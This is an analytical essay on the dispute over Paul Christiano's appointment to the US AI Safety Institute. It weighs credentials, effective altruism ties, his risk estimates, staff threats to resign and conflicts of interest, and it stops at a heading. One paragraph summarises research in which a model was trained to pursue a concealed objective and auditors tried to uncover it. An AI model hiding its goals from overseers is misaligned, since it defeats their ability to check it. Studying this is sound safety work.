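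Accounts differ on whether Cairncross left amicably or was forced out. A Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, cited a person familiar with the change who said President Trump had supported firing him because he lacked the credentials to do the job effectively. According to Hanson (2026) in *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos*, Axios reported both versions. Two of its sources called the departure amicable, while two White House officials said Stephen Miller, the new chief of staff, had pushed Cairncross out, and one of them gave his weak cyber credentials as the reason. A White House official confirmed to Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, that he was leaving, but this doesn't establish the reason for his departure.

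All of these sources are anonymous, and both accounts could be true, since the White House may have forced him out and still parted with him on good terms. The choice of Kirsten Davies as his successor fits the account about credentials, because she was the Pentagon's chief information officer and had been a senior cybersecurity executive at companies including Unilever.

But Cairncross's background was the same in November 2026 as when Trump nominated him, so it can't explain the timing. Outages had just hit Microsoft, several banks and the air traffic system. The Wall Street Journal reported that he had clashed with colleagues and industry officials over how to oversee AI models. Two sources told Axios that the White House wanted time to get a successor confirmed before Democrats took over the Senate in January.

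The case is therefore weak evidence that an administrator can't do such a job. None of the accounts describes a decision that a technically trained director would have made differently, and officials said they had no evidence that a cyberattack caused the outages. But Cairncross did face a political risk that any non-technical director of an AI institute would share. People close to the administration could cite his lack of a technical background when it wanted him gone, even though it had accepted this when it appointed him.

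### Better evidence than credentials

Credentials are most informative when a profession agrees on what good work is. A hospital can learn something from a medical licence because doctors broadly agree on how to test whether someone can practise safely. AI evaluation has few such agreements. Kapoor points out that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act, even on tasks as simple as booking a flight.

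Neither a doctorate in computer science nor a job at a frontier company is much evidence that someone would judge a dangerous model correctly. The doctorate shows that they can do research, and the job shows that the company wanted to employ them. NIST seems to accept part of this already, since education doesn't count towards qualifying for the institute's engineering posts. Collins and Evans also consider credentials a poor way for outsiders to choose between experts, and prefer track record and relevant experience.

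Published evaluations let other specialists inspect a researcher's track record, including what the researcher counted as success, how many attempts they made, and how hard they pushed the model. Burns has such a record as a co-author of MMLU, an exam of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects that AI companies used for years to compare their language models.

Replication is a harder test because a separate team repeats or rechecks the work. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) rechecked a sample of MMLU's questions by hand and estimated that about 6.5% of the whole set contained errors. Among the virology questions checked, 57% had errors. Large question sets usually contain mistakes, so these are little reason to fault the people who wrote the exam. But virology is close to what safety institutes work on, and nobody could have predicted the errors from the question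 writers' qualifications.

Evaluations of frontier models are harder to replicate, because a company controls access to its model and may replace it within months. The US and UK institutes could partly avoid this problem by testing the same model separately and comparing results only at the end. Another method is to plant a fault in a model and see whether evaluators find it, since the right answer is then known. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and challenged four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed could only query the model, without access to its internals or training data. A government could test candidates for chief scientist in much the same way.

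Judging an institute's technical credibility depends mostly on what it publishes. When the Trump administration stopped the US institute from publishing its assessments, outsiders lost a way to judge both the models and the institute's leaders.

That leaves the judgement of peers, but AI researchers are divided into rival schools. Some put the risk of catastrophe first, some regard that as a distraction from present harms such as discrimination, and others think both groups exaggerate. Praise from a candidate's own school may reflect little more than shared beliefs. It would be more useful to ask researchers from a rival school whether they would accept a result from the candidate that contradicted their own views.

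By that standard, the endorsements of Christiano that Axios published in 2024 are weak evidence of his technical credibility, because neither Susan Rice nor Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, works on frontier models. The spread of RLHF is better evidence. Companies whose leading researchers disagree sharply about AI risk have spent their own money on the method, including some whose scientists think fears like Christiano's are badly overblown. Its adoption is more direct evidence of skill at training models than of skill at testing them.

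## Why was Paul Christiano's appointment contested?

Paul Christiano's published critics objected to his beliefs and associates, to how the Commerce Department had chosen him, and to the kind of work they thought he would bring to NIST. They said little about whether he could test an AI model. Some of their complaints were really about the new institute, and the first of these came before the press had linked him to it.

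### From the House letter to the Senate's questions

In late 2023 NIST was planning research grants connected with the institute. On 14 December six members of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, about how the agency would fund this research. Three were from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). They included the committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and Jay Obernolte, who later wrote the bill to put the institute into law.

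The six lawmakers praised NIST's work on AI in general. According to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023), they were concerned that the institute might fund outside organisations with no guarantee that the research would be transparent. They also criticised NIST for failing to announce a competition for the grants, according to a Politico report that VentureBeat cited. One possible recipient was RAND, which VentureBeat described as having ties to technology billionaires, the AI industry and effective altruism.

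In early March 2024, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment, citing at least two anonymous sources with direct knowledge. One source said the Commerce Department had rushed him through hiring without anyone knowing until that day. Staff reportedly feared that his links to effective altruism and longtermism could compromise the institute's objectivity. VentureBeat also wrote that the choice was said to come directly from the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, but didn't make clear who had said so. Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had not replied to its requests for comment by publication.

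VentureBeat did not name anyone who had made such a threat or say how many people had, so its report is evidence of anger inside NIST but not of how widespread it was. The following week, The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* went further, describing the threats as a brewing mutiny against a "leading AI doomer", a mocking term for someone who expects AI to destroy humanity.

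Raimondo went ahead with the appointment on 16 April, more than a month after the leak. In the Commerce Department's announcement, Locascio welcomed the new leadership team and said it would help establish the measurement science behind safe AI. She was an under secretary in the same administration and could hardly have said anything else, so her welcome isn't evidence of what NIST's scientists thought. The word "doomer" also appeared in a headline about the appointment, in SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024).

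The dispute reached the Senate on 1 July, when Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, wrote to Raimondo about her department's AI staff (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He complained that some officials who might receive AI companies' confidential data had close ties to the companies that dominate the industry. His first example, in a footnote, was Christiano, whom he described as the head of the AI Safety Institute.

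Kelly was the institute's director. Christiano was its head of AI safety, one of several senior staff under her. Calling him the director is an easy mistake, but it exaggerates his power. Press coverage that July attributed the same claim to a committee memo.

Cruz also had a different concern from the NIST staff in VentureBeat's report. They worried about a movement that fears AI, while he suspected that big AI companies were shaping policy to keep out competitors. He did raise effective altruism elsewhere in the letter, which opened an investigation into government staff whose salaries come from outside organisations. In a later letter to RAND, also published by the Senate Commerce Committee, he asked about its part in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI.

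Some people who were uneasy about the appointment still supported the institute. On 29 July, the Federation of American Scientists (2024), a science policy group, joined a letter from 50 organisations asking the Senate committee to establish the institute in law and keep it inside NIST. Four months earlier, Divyansh Kaushik, a member of the federation's staff, had been the most prominent person to publicly sympathise with the worried scientists.

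### What Christiano did at the institute

Kelly, the director Christiano was hired to serve under, left in February 2025, shortly after President Trump took office (Insurance Journal, *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role*, 2025). Christiano stayed through the change of administration and the institute's first renaming. At some point his title changed from head of AI safety to senior technical adviser.

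He still held that post in September 2026, when he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The foundation described his government role in the present tense, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) says that he "served" as an adviser, which suggests that he had left. The foundation added that he would recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. This recusal covered the work the institute had hired him to do.

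Christiano's own contribution is hard to measure because the institute publishes in its own name. His main tasks, according to his official NIST biography, *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), were to design and run tests of frontier models, especially for abilities that matter to national security, and to contribute to guidance on such tests and on reducing the risks they reveal.

In July 2024, while Christiano was at the institute, NIST published the institute's draft guidance for developers on evaluating and reducing risks. The institute also tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before the end of that year. Christiano was responsible for the testing, so it seems reasonable to credit him with a good part of it. How much of the guidance he wrote is unknown.

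### His links to effective altruism

VentureBeat reported that Christiano was known for his ties to effective altruism and longtermism, but did not describe them. It said many people see effective altruists as a rich, influential and cult-like group, best known for Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

Bankman-Fried's crimes are not evidence of how Christiano would run a test. To show that the link compromised him, a critic would need more specific evidence, such as money that depended on his findings or an occasion when he changed a finding to suit the movement. None of the reporting on his appointment includes either.

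The objection is stronger when it is about a whole institution. If an institute's head of testing, grant recipients and outside reviewers all come from one intellectual circle with the same few funders, they will tend to make the same mistakes, even if each of them is honest and competent, and nobody will be well placed to notice. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, has argued since 2022 that money from effective altruists has steered AI research towards speculative dangers. RAND's possible grant and Christiano's possible appointment came to light within three months of each other, so it was not unreasonable for NIST's scientists to suspect a pattern.

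The leadership team Raimondo announced doesn't fit the pattern very well, since most of Christiano's senior colleagues came from government or universities. The institute's later research agreement with METR is a better reason for concern, because METR grew out of a testing project that Christiano started. An official should stay out of decisions about his old project, whatever movement he belongs to.

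### His probabilities of disaster

SiliconANGLE introduced Christiano as a man who had once predicted a 50% chance that AI development would end in doom for humanity, and The Daily Beast also reported that he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at "50/50". The figure had circulated since at least April 2023, when a Twitter post that The Daily Beast reproduced said he expected a 50% chance of "doom" once AI systems reached human-level intelligence.

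Christiano distinguishes "doom" from "wiping out humanity" in his estimates. He published a set of them in 2023, and the table gives the main ones alongside those from his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano 2026). He used "powerful AI" to mean AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Year | Outcome | His estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI systems take over | 22% |
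| 2023 | Most people die within ten years of powerful AI, from any cause | 20% |
| 2023 | Most people die because AI systems take over | 11% |
| 2023 | Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |
| 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control within one year | 4% |
| 2026 | The same within three years | 15% |

Only the 46% estimate is close to the press's figure, and it includes futures in which people survive but lose control of their future. His estimate that most people would die was less than half as high. He gave 11% for deaths caused by an AI takeover, which is what most readers would understand by "AI wiping out humanity". The critics who quoted 50% had used the estimate for his broadest category of outcomes as if it applied to one of the narrowest.

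It is still extraordinary for an official to believe there is an 11% chance that most people will die. A reader alarmed by 50% may not be much reassured by the lower figure.

Christiano had also warned readers not to rely on the numbers. In 2023 he called them best guesses meant to convey his beliefs, and said he had no calibrated model that produced them. (A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time.) He said his answer might be 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Only one estimate had much to do with his job, a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans would take over, which is part of the 22%. He said he had thought about the rest only in passing. In 2026 he likewise described his new numbers as subjective beliefs rather than the product of a model with "precise or stable estimates".

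Given this caveat, nobody can fairly accuse Christiano of passing off guesses as measurements. But if the estimates are that rough, they should not influence how an institute scores a test, and NIST's scientists had good reason to want an assurance that they wouldn't.

Christiano wrote that he "now" believes there is a meaningful risk in the very near term, which suggests he has become more worried since joining the government. His estimates can't show this directly, because most of those from 2023 are counted from the arrival of powerful AI, whenever that may be, while those from 2026 are counted in calendar years. The 2026 figures also imply that the annual risk rises. If the risk is 4% in the first year and 15% over three, it averages about 6% in each of the second and third years.

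### A rushed process

Kaushik defended the speed of the hiring. He wrote on X that people should celebrate if the department could hire someone quickly, and that the executive order's tight deadlines required it. The order gave federal agencies over 100 tasks, many due within 180 days, or by late April 2024. Raimondo named Christiano eleven days before that deadline. In his letter, Cruz made the opposite complaint about hiring. The White House had announced that agencies had finished every 180-day task after hiring only 150 people for AI roles, and Cruz wanted to know who had done the work.

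Federal law also allows fast hiring. Appointing Christiano quickly would have been proper if NIST had used direct-hire authority and posted the job. The Commerce Department has never said whether NIST did so.

Raimondo's role matters more, and whether it was improper depends on the type of post. A cabinet secretary is free to choose a political appointee. Civil servants are supposed to fill career posts on merit, and a secretary who told them whom to pick would undermine that system even if she picked well. VentureBeat called the post non-political. The fact that Christiano stayed after the other party took the White House also suggests it was a career post, because political appointees normally leave at that point.

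The staff's complaint would be serious if true, but the evidence for it is thin. The claim that the appointment was rushed came from one anonymous source, and VentureBeat gave no details of what Raimondo had done. Her announcing the appointment doesn't support the claim, since she announced everyone else's as well. More than a month passed between the leak and the announcement, which gave NIST's leaders time to object, but they may have had no power to stop her.

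The House members had complained that NIST planned to award grants without announcing a competition, and three months later NIST's own staff made a similar complaint about Christiano's appointment. The department could have answered both complaints by publishing its criteria and selection process. This would have taken little effort and would probably have reflected well on Christiano.

### A shift towards hypothetical risks

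NIST's reputation rests on careful measurement. It claims "rigorous traceability" as a core competence, meaning that a measurement can be linked through an unbroken chain of comparisons to an agreed reference. A shop's scales are accurate because they were checked against a weight, which was checked against a better weight, and so on up to a national standard. No such chain exists for dangerous AI, because there is no reference model with a known level of ability to help build a weapon.

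Kaushik understood the scientists' discomfort. He told VentureBeat that NIST had always done "methodical measurement research that is highly grounded", and that evaluating general-purpose models for hypothetical risks was uncharted territory. He wanted the institute to use NIST's strengths rather than remake the agency's mission. If the appointment drove out NIST's "superstar scientists", he hoped Raimondo would reconsider it, given what she stood to lose.

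Kaushik defended Christiano in the same interview, calling him "extremely qualified" to work on the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers that the executive order specifically assigned to NIST and the institute. That is probably too generous, because Christiano knows how to draw hidden abilities out of a model but is not a biologist or a weapons specialist.

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, would object to the tasks no matter who carried them out. She and Gebru have long argued that talk of AI destroying humanity distracts from the harm AI systems already do, such as discrimination and the exploitation of workers. They also think such talk flatters AI companies by exaggerating what their products can do. NIST worked on some of these harms before the institute existed. Its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023,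 deals with harmful bias at length.

An AI-assisted biological attack that kills millions is "hypothetical", but testers can find out whether a given model will correct a beginner's mistakes in a dangerous laboratory procedure. NIST has long done similar work in other fields. It studies how buildings behave in earthquakes and fires to prevent disasters that may never happen to a given building. But engineers can compare their predictions with damage from many past earthquakes, while AI testers have had little to compare theirs with.

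Christiano is not much to blame for the shift, which President Biden ordered months before the appointment. The Trump administration went further, removing "safety" from the institute's name while keeping its tests for cyber and biological dangers. If present harms deserve more of NIST's attention, as Bender and Gebru believe, replacing one official would not have achieved that.

### When is a belief about risk a bias?

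Anyone who knows enough to run these tests has some opinion about the danger. That opinion is a professional judgement if it rests on relevant knowledge and changes with the evidence, but it is a bias if it alters how the person collects or reads the evidence.

Suppose two testers examine the same model. Before the test, Ann puts the chance that it is dangerous at 20% and Ben puts it at 1%. They get a result that is ten times more likely to come from a dangerous model than from a harmless one. By Bayes' rule, each should multiply their odds by ten. Ann's odds go from 1:4 to 10:4, or about 71%. Ben's go from 1:99 to 10:99, or about 9%. They still disagree, but neither has made a mistake. After three independent results of that strength, Ben would be at 91% and Ann above 99%.

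They need to agree on the factor of ten, which describes the test and which a government institute can estimate and publish. Ann would be biased if she called the result a hundred times likelier because she already expected danger, or if she dismissed a reassuring result that she would have accepted from someone else's model. Ben would be biased if he did the reverse. If Ben were certain that the risk was zero, no evidence could change his mind, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. A tester who was certain of disaster would be just as useless, because evidence couldn't change that tester's mind either.

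By this test Christiano does fairly well, though the evidence is incomplete. In 2023, replying to someone who thought disaster was more than 95% likely without radical change, he said he had very little idea how real a problem AI takeover would be. He had no more sympathy for people confident that it would be hard to prevent than for people confident that it would be easy. In 2026 he gave reasons for his increased concern, including the recent growth in AI's capabilities and public evidence from incidents involving AI agents, but he did not say what would make him less concerned. There is also no published evaluation under his name in which he reported something that cut against his own view, which would be the best evidence.

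Suppose Raimondo had appointed someone who had publicly called the risk of catastrophe negligible. The press would probably not have given this person a nickname, but the same worry would apply. In one respect it would be greater, because false reassurance is harder to catch than a false claim to have broken a model. A worried tester who claims to have broken a model has to produce the attack, and the company can rerun it to check. A tester who expects to find nothing may stop after twenty attempts and report that the model refused them all, and an outsider can't tell from that report whether an untried attack would have worked.

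Testers who worry about AI may mistake a vague answer about viruses for a dangerous one, or spend the whole budget on the disasters they fear and leave ordinary failures untested. Rerunning the attack won't reveal either mistake, so someone with different views may have to look at the results.

People also often choose a career because they think a problem is serious. Most epidemiologists who watch for pandemics believe that pandemics are a grave threat, and few people would want to replace them with epidemiologists who don't. The comparison is limited because epidemiologists can base their estimates on past pandemics, while Christiano had no comparable events to draw on. His worry was a reasonable qualification for examining frontier models closely, but it gave him no special authority to say what the government should do about them.

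### Objections that would outlast him

If Christiano had turned the job down and Raimondo had given it to a veteran NIST scientist with no links to effective altruism and no published estimates of the chance of disaster, two of the four objections would have disappeared. The department would still have had to explain how it chose its staff, and the new head of AI safety would still have had to measure dangers for which there was no agreed reference.

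Open protocols are the best answer to objections about method. Before a test, the institute could write down how many attempts its staff will make, what tools the model will have and what result will count as dangerous. Outside researchers, ideally including some who think the risks are exaggerated, could then check whether the staff had kept to the plan. The head of testing's beliefs would matter much less, because a reader could see where they had affected the result. Christiano asks for something similar from AI companies, which he thinks the world should judge by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

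The institute has done this only in part. It published its guidance in draft, which let critics object before it was final. But outsiders can't check tests they never see, and according to Transformer, the Trump administration stopped the institute from publishing its assessments of models in June 2026. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a detailed protocol for a biological weapons test could help someone build such a weapon. Reviewers with security clearances could check those tests in private, as long as someone other than the head of testing chose the reviewers.

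## What does a threat to resign tell us?

Raimondo appointed Christiano in April 2024 despite a press report that NIST staff had threatened to resign over the choice. A threat to resign can show how strongly staff object to an appointment, but not whether they are right, and it is often poor evidence that they will leave.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the usual account of these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who think their organisation is getting worse can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Loyal employees tend to put off leaving and try harder to change things from inside.

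A threat to resign is a complaint backed by the possibility of leaving. The person making it probably wants to stay, since someone who had simply lost interest could take another job without warning anybody. The complaint carries weight because managers have to consider what they would lose if the person left. But this also gives staff a reason to exaggerate, because a threat works if managers believe it, even if the person doesn't mean it.

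Hirschman also pointed out that people who leave an organisation whose work affects everyone are still affected by it. A driver who switches to another make of car no longer has to care how good the old one is. A NIST scientist who resigns because she thinks the institute will misjudge dangerous models still lives in a country that relies on its judgement, and she loses whatever influence she had over it. The people who care most about the work may therefore have the best reasons to stay.

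Loyalty doesn't always delay exit, though. In *Civil servant exodus*, Kucinskas and Zylan describe research by the sociologist Elizabeth Hoffman on workers at an employee-owned food distribution company. These workers were strongly attached to the company, yet they mentioned leaving over a grievance more often than workers at a conventional firm. Hoffman concluded that their zeal for the company's mission made them more likely to consider leaving when they felt betrayed.

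### When a threat is worth believing

Outsiders learn most from a threat to resign when the staff making it give their names, because they will look foolish if they stay. The share of staff threatening to leave also matters, since three departures could stop the work of a team of ten but may go unnoticed in a large agency. The reason for the threat shows what would change the staff's minds. A proper competition for the post would satisfy people who object to a rushed process, but not people who object to the candidate's beliefs.

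A threat to resign is also stronger evidence of a serious objection if the staff would lose something by leaving. An engineer who could double her income at an AI company gives up little by resigning, so her threat is weaker evidence than the same threat from a measurement scientist with few other employers to choose from. Finally, we can check whether the staff followed through, but this is a fair test only if managers refuse the demand. If managers drop the candidate, nobody finds out whether the staff meant it.

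VentureBeat's March 2024 report does badly on most of these points. It gave reasons but no names or numbers, so readers can't judge what the staff or NIST would have lost if the staff had left. Some readers online doubted that the two anonymous sources worked at NIST, because VentureBeat described them only as having direct knowledge and would probably have mentioned it if they were employees. Their doubt is reasonable, but a source who was afraid of being traced might have asked the reporter to leave out where they worked.

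The Commerce Department never confirmed the threats, and it doesn't comment on its staffing. Kaushik, who sympathised with the scientists, wrote on X that threats to quit would be serious "if true". Raimondo refused the demand, which was a fair test of whether the staff would follow through. Ars Technica looked for public statements from NIST staff suggesting they might step down and found none, but its article, excerpted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, came out on 17 April 2024, one day after the announcement.

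### How far should the report change a reader's mind?

Bayes' rule is one way to combine these pieces of evidence. The figures below illustrate the method and are not estimates from data.

Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a substantial group of NIST staff would leave over the appointment. A report like VentureBeat's is 60% likely to appear if the group exists, and still 30% likely if it doesn't, because one or two angry employees could prompt much the same article. No visible resignation then follows, which is 30% likely if the group exists, since people can leave quietly, and 95% likely if it doesn't.

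The table follows 1,000 imaginary cases through these steps.

| Evidence | Cases with such a group | Cases without one | Chance that the group exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Report of anonymous threats | 60 | 270 | 18% |
| Report, then no visible resignation | 18 | about 257 | 7% |
| Report, then a visible resignation | 42 | about 14 | 76% |

The report nearly doubles the probability, but the lack of resignations then brings it below where it started. A reader who began at 30% would also end lower, at about 21%.

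Named resignations would have changed the result greatly. Suppose several people resign by name and blame the appointment in 30 of the 60 cases with a group, but in only 3 of the 270 without one. Given such resignations, the chance that the group exists would be 30 in 33, or about 91%.

The 7% estimate assumes that staff had had time to leave. Ars Technica looked more than a month after the leak but only a day after the announcement, and few people resign that fast. If silence at that point was 80% likely even with a substantial group ready to resign, the estimate rises to about 16%. The silence in April 2024 was therefore weak evidence against such a group, and would have become stronger only if it had lasted for months.

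Repetition can mislead a reader in the other direction. The Daily Beast's story of a mutiny only retold VentureBeat's report. Anyone who counted it as a second, independent report would raise their estimate from 18% to about 31% without learning anything new.

### How often do unhappy officials leave?

Many more officials think about leaving than leave. Government Executive's *Who Is Most Likely to Leave Government During the First Year* (2017) describes a survey in which one in four federal employees were at least considering leaving because of President Trump's first election. Considering leaving is a much weaker commitment than threatening to leave, and past elections have led to far fewer departures than the survey figure would suggest.

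Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) provide the best figures in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*. They used the personnel records of 3.5 million civilian employees outside the defence departments from 1988 to 2011. They left out political appointees and estimated how likely each remaining employee was to leave in a given year, allowing for age, education, occupation, agency, length of service and local unemployment.

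Elections mainly affected departures among career members of the Senior Executive Service, the roughly 7,000 top managers who work most closely with political appointees. Their annual departure rate rose from 7.7% to 9.3% in a new president's first year, or about 110 extra departures. The rate fell by 0.4 percentage points in the grades just below them, perhaps because people stayed to compete for the vacant posts. It hardly changed across the whole workforce.

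Bolton and his co-authors also used experts' ratings to classify agencies as liberal, moderate or conservative. Over three years, about 19.75% of senior executives would normally leave an agency that was a high priority for the president and broadly in line with the president's views. The rate rose by nearly a third, to 25.85%, if a new president took office in that time whose views clashed with the agency's mission and who gave it low priority. About three-quarters of the executives still stayed.

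In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registration data. They found large partisan cycles among political appointees but none in the civil service. This may be compatible with what Bolton and colleagues found, because senior executives make up only about 0.6% of the yearly records in their study, so a rise in executive departures would barely show in an average for the whole civil service.

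Personnel records don't show why anyone left. Lewis and Limbocker point out that a president may target particular executives, or executives may expect conflict and leave before the new president arrives. Interviews reveal more of the reasons, but cover fewer people. Kucinskas and Zylan interviewed dozens of federal civil servants between 2017 and 2021. About 80% described a conflict between their own values, the standards of their job and what political leaders expected of them, but only a little over a quarter eventually left the government.

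Staff who stay may do less to build expertise. Richardson (2017) argues in *The Politicization of Federal Agencies and Its Consequences* that politicisation, defined as concentrating influence over policy among political appointees, reduces an agency's expertise by increasing turnover and discouraging staff from building knowledge. In a later survey of federal executives, Richardson found that those who thought their agency was politicised were more likely to leave and less likely to do things that build expertise. Executives who disagreed with their political appointees were also more likely to see the agency as politicised, so disagreement may explain part of the link.

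Soni, Mistur and Emidy find in *The interactive effects of professionalism and politicization* that federal employees in more professional agencies are less likely to intend to leave, but that this benefit is weaker where political appointees make up more of the staff.

These studies apply only loosely to Christiano, who seems to have held a career post. They are relevant mainly to the unproven claim that Raimondo chose him herself. They also describe ordinary changes of president, so their results may not apply to the mass dismissals of 2025. But they suggest that if NIST's scientists had lost faith in the institute, some would probably have stayed and put less effort into their work, and a count of resignations would have missed that part of the damage.

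### Why experts tend to have opinions

*Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) presents a mathematical model of why officials become experts. In the model, a legislature employs an official for up to two periods. In each period the official picks a policy *x*, and the outcome is *x* + *ω*, where *ω* stands for everything the official doesn't control. The legislature wants the outcome to be zero, while the official may prefer a different value. The legislature sets the official's discretion, *D*, and the official can then pick any policy between −*D* and *D*.

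An official who makes the effort to become an expert learns *ω* before choosing. Some officials, the "zealots" of the title, care about the outcome. The "slackers" care only about pay, and could earn more elsewhere in the second period. Slackers never become experts, because knowing *ω* doesn't increase their pay, and they leave after one period. Zealots make the effort if they expect enough discretion to use what they learn and enough job security to keep using it.

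Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose becoming an expert costs a zealot 10 units of effort, using her expertise is worth 8 units to her in each period, and staying for the second period costs her 3 in lost pay. One period isn't enough, because 8 is less than 10. Two periods are, because 8 + 8 − 3 = 13. If her chance of keeping the job is *p*, her expected benefit is 8 + 5*p*, so she will make the effort only if *p* is above 0.4. (The full model also takes account of what her successor would do.)

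Job protections can have a large effect on that chance. Goehring found that after an American state took jobs out of its merit system, dismissals rose by 5 to 10 percentage points within six months, depending on the agency. Goehring found no evidence that Democrats were more likely to be dismissed than Republicans, so staff of any political view would have had less reason to spend years learning a job they might lose.

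In the model, a legislature that withholds discretion gets officials who know little and soon leave. If it grants discretion, it gets experts who shift policy somewhat towards their own preferences, which Gailmard and Patty call "politicized competence". It can't get experts who have no policy preferences, because such people would have no reason to become experts. The legislature avoids this trade-off only when the zealots happen to want exactly what it wants.

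On this view, an AI institute should expect its best staff to care about policy, both the measurement scientists already at NIST and the people who join because they fear AI. That concern is another reason to doubt threats to resign. A zealot still cares about the outcome after she leaves, so she can leave more easily if her successor is likely to share her views. A scientist who expected NIST to fill her post with someone who shared Christiano's outlook had more reason to stay.

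However, the model fits an AI institute imperfectly, because it concerns skills that are worth more inside the government than outside it, such as knowing an agency's procedures. An engineer who learns to break frontier models can sell that skill to an AI company, so she has a reason to learn it even without discretion or a secure job.

A test result also differs from a policy. An official in the model uses her discretion to move the outcome towards what she wants, but an evaluator who did this to a finding would be falsifying it. An institute can give its staff wide discretion over which dangers to study but require them to follow a written protocol when they report their findings. It could then attract people who care about the work without letting their preferences decide the results.

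### Staff, outside experts and the public

Even a well-documented threat would have shown only that the appointment had reduced the institute's legitimacy among NIST's staff, meaning their acceptance that it is fit to judge AI models. When that happens, staff may leave, make less effort or stop passing on unwelcome findings. Moynihan warns in *What research tells us about politicization and state capacity* that politicisation discourages officials from reporting facts their leaders would rather not hear. For an institute that reports on dangerous models, withheld findings could be worse than a few resignations.

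Outside experts can withdraw their acceptance by declining to work with the institute or ignoring its results. They were divided over Christiano's appointment in 2024, but the letter from 50 organisations that July showed that the institute still had plenty of support outside NIST.

Most people have probably never heard of the institute's head of AI safety, and they may judge the institute's findings partly by who is in power. A field experiment with 5,566 people used a real case in which the Environmental Protection Agency had endorsed spraying citrus crops with antibiotics under both Trump and Biden. The scientific arguments were the same, but support for spraying was 26% lower when the researchers linked the endorsement to the administration of the party that people opposed. An institute could lose public trust in this way even if its staff were content.

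Americans are also divided about whether political appointments are a problem. Moynihan's *Trump has polarized how the public views politicization* reports that about a quarter of Americans agreed in 2024 that presidents should be able to fill any government job with people who agree with their policies. A year later, four in ten agreed, almost entirely because support among Republicans had risen from about a third to nearly two-thirds. An appointment that outrages an agency's staff may therefore seem proper to much of the public.

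### Objectivity or the incumbent profession?

Kaushik's advice to reconsider an appointment that drives out good scientists is sensible in a single case. But as a general rule, it would give existing staff a veto over appointments, which they might use to protect their own profession.

An institute that tests AI systems could move money, posts and prestige from NIST's measurement scientists to people with different training. Those scientists could sincerely believe they were defending objectivity while also defending the importance of their own methods. The model makes this more plausible, because the experts who stay in it are those with aims of their own, but it isn't evidence of what anyone at NIST wanted.

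A veto would also have harmed the institute in this case, because its other leaders had little experience of frontier models. Groups other than measurement scientists would use such a veto too. If most of an institute's staff had come from AI safety research, they could threaten to leave over a director who thought the risks were exaggerated, and they would probably also say that they were protecting the institute's objectivity.

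Elected leaders have a claim to choose the people who carry out their policies. Moynihan accepts that politicised agencies are more responsive to a president in a narrow sense, but argues that a president gets less done through a weakened agency. By that reasoning, a minister should treat a credible threat to resign as a warning that an appointment would weaken the agency, but may still decide that the appointment is worth it.

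One way to judge the motive behind an objection is to ask whether the same people would raise it against one of their own. NIST's scientists complained of a rushed process, and if that was their real concern, they should have been just as unhappy had Raimondo rushed through a veteran NIST physicist. Their objection to Christiano's links with effective altruism is harder to test, because few NIST veterans would have had such links. It would also help to know whether the scientists would have accepted a safeguard, such as outside review of his tests, or only a different candidate. VentureBeat's article doesn't cover this, and nobody else could ask the scientists because they were anonymous.

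## Can people with ties to AI companies judge those companies fairly?

People who have built a frontier model are the best at testing one, and only a handful of companies employ them. An institute that wants their skills has to hire from the companies it examines, and those companies are also the most likely to hire its staff when they leave. A move in either direction can create a conflict of interest, a financial or personal stake that could bias an official's judgement.

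Recruiting from nonprofits doesn't fully avoid ties to AI companies. Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) traced the connections of the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The funder had given OpenAI $30 million, and its main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. One of its officers sat on Anthropic's board, and its former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. A researcher who depended on its grants would have had indirect ties to both companies without ever having worked for an AI company.

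### Shares, future jobs, old colleagues and outside pay

Shares are the easiest tie to deal with. An official who owns part of a company gains when it does well, but the stake can be valued and often sold. Britain faced this problem when it chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair its institute.

A tester's hope of a future job is harder to see. It may tempt them to go easy on any company that might hire them, though they could also impress an employer by finding flaws that everyone else missed.

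Loyalty to former colleagues can make a tester accept a weak explanation because it comes from someone they trust. A researcher who left a company in anger may instead be too quick to believe the worst of its models.

When an outside organisation pays an official's salary, the official may feel answerable to it as well as to the government, even if they have never worked for an AI company or owned shares in one.

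### What US law requires

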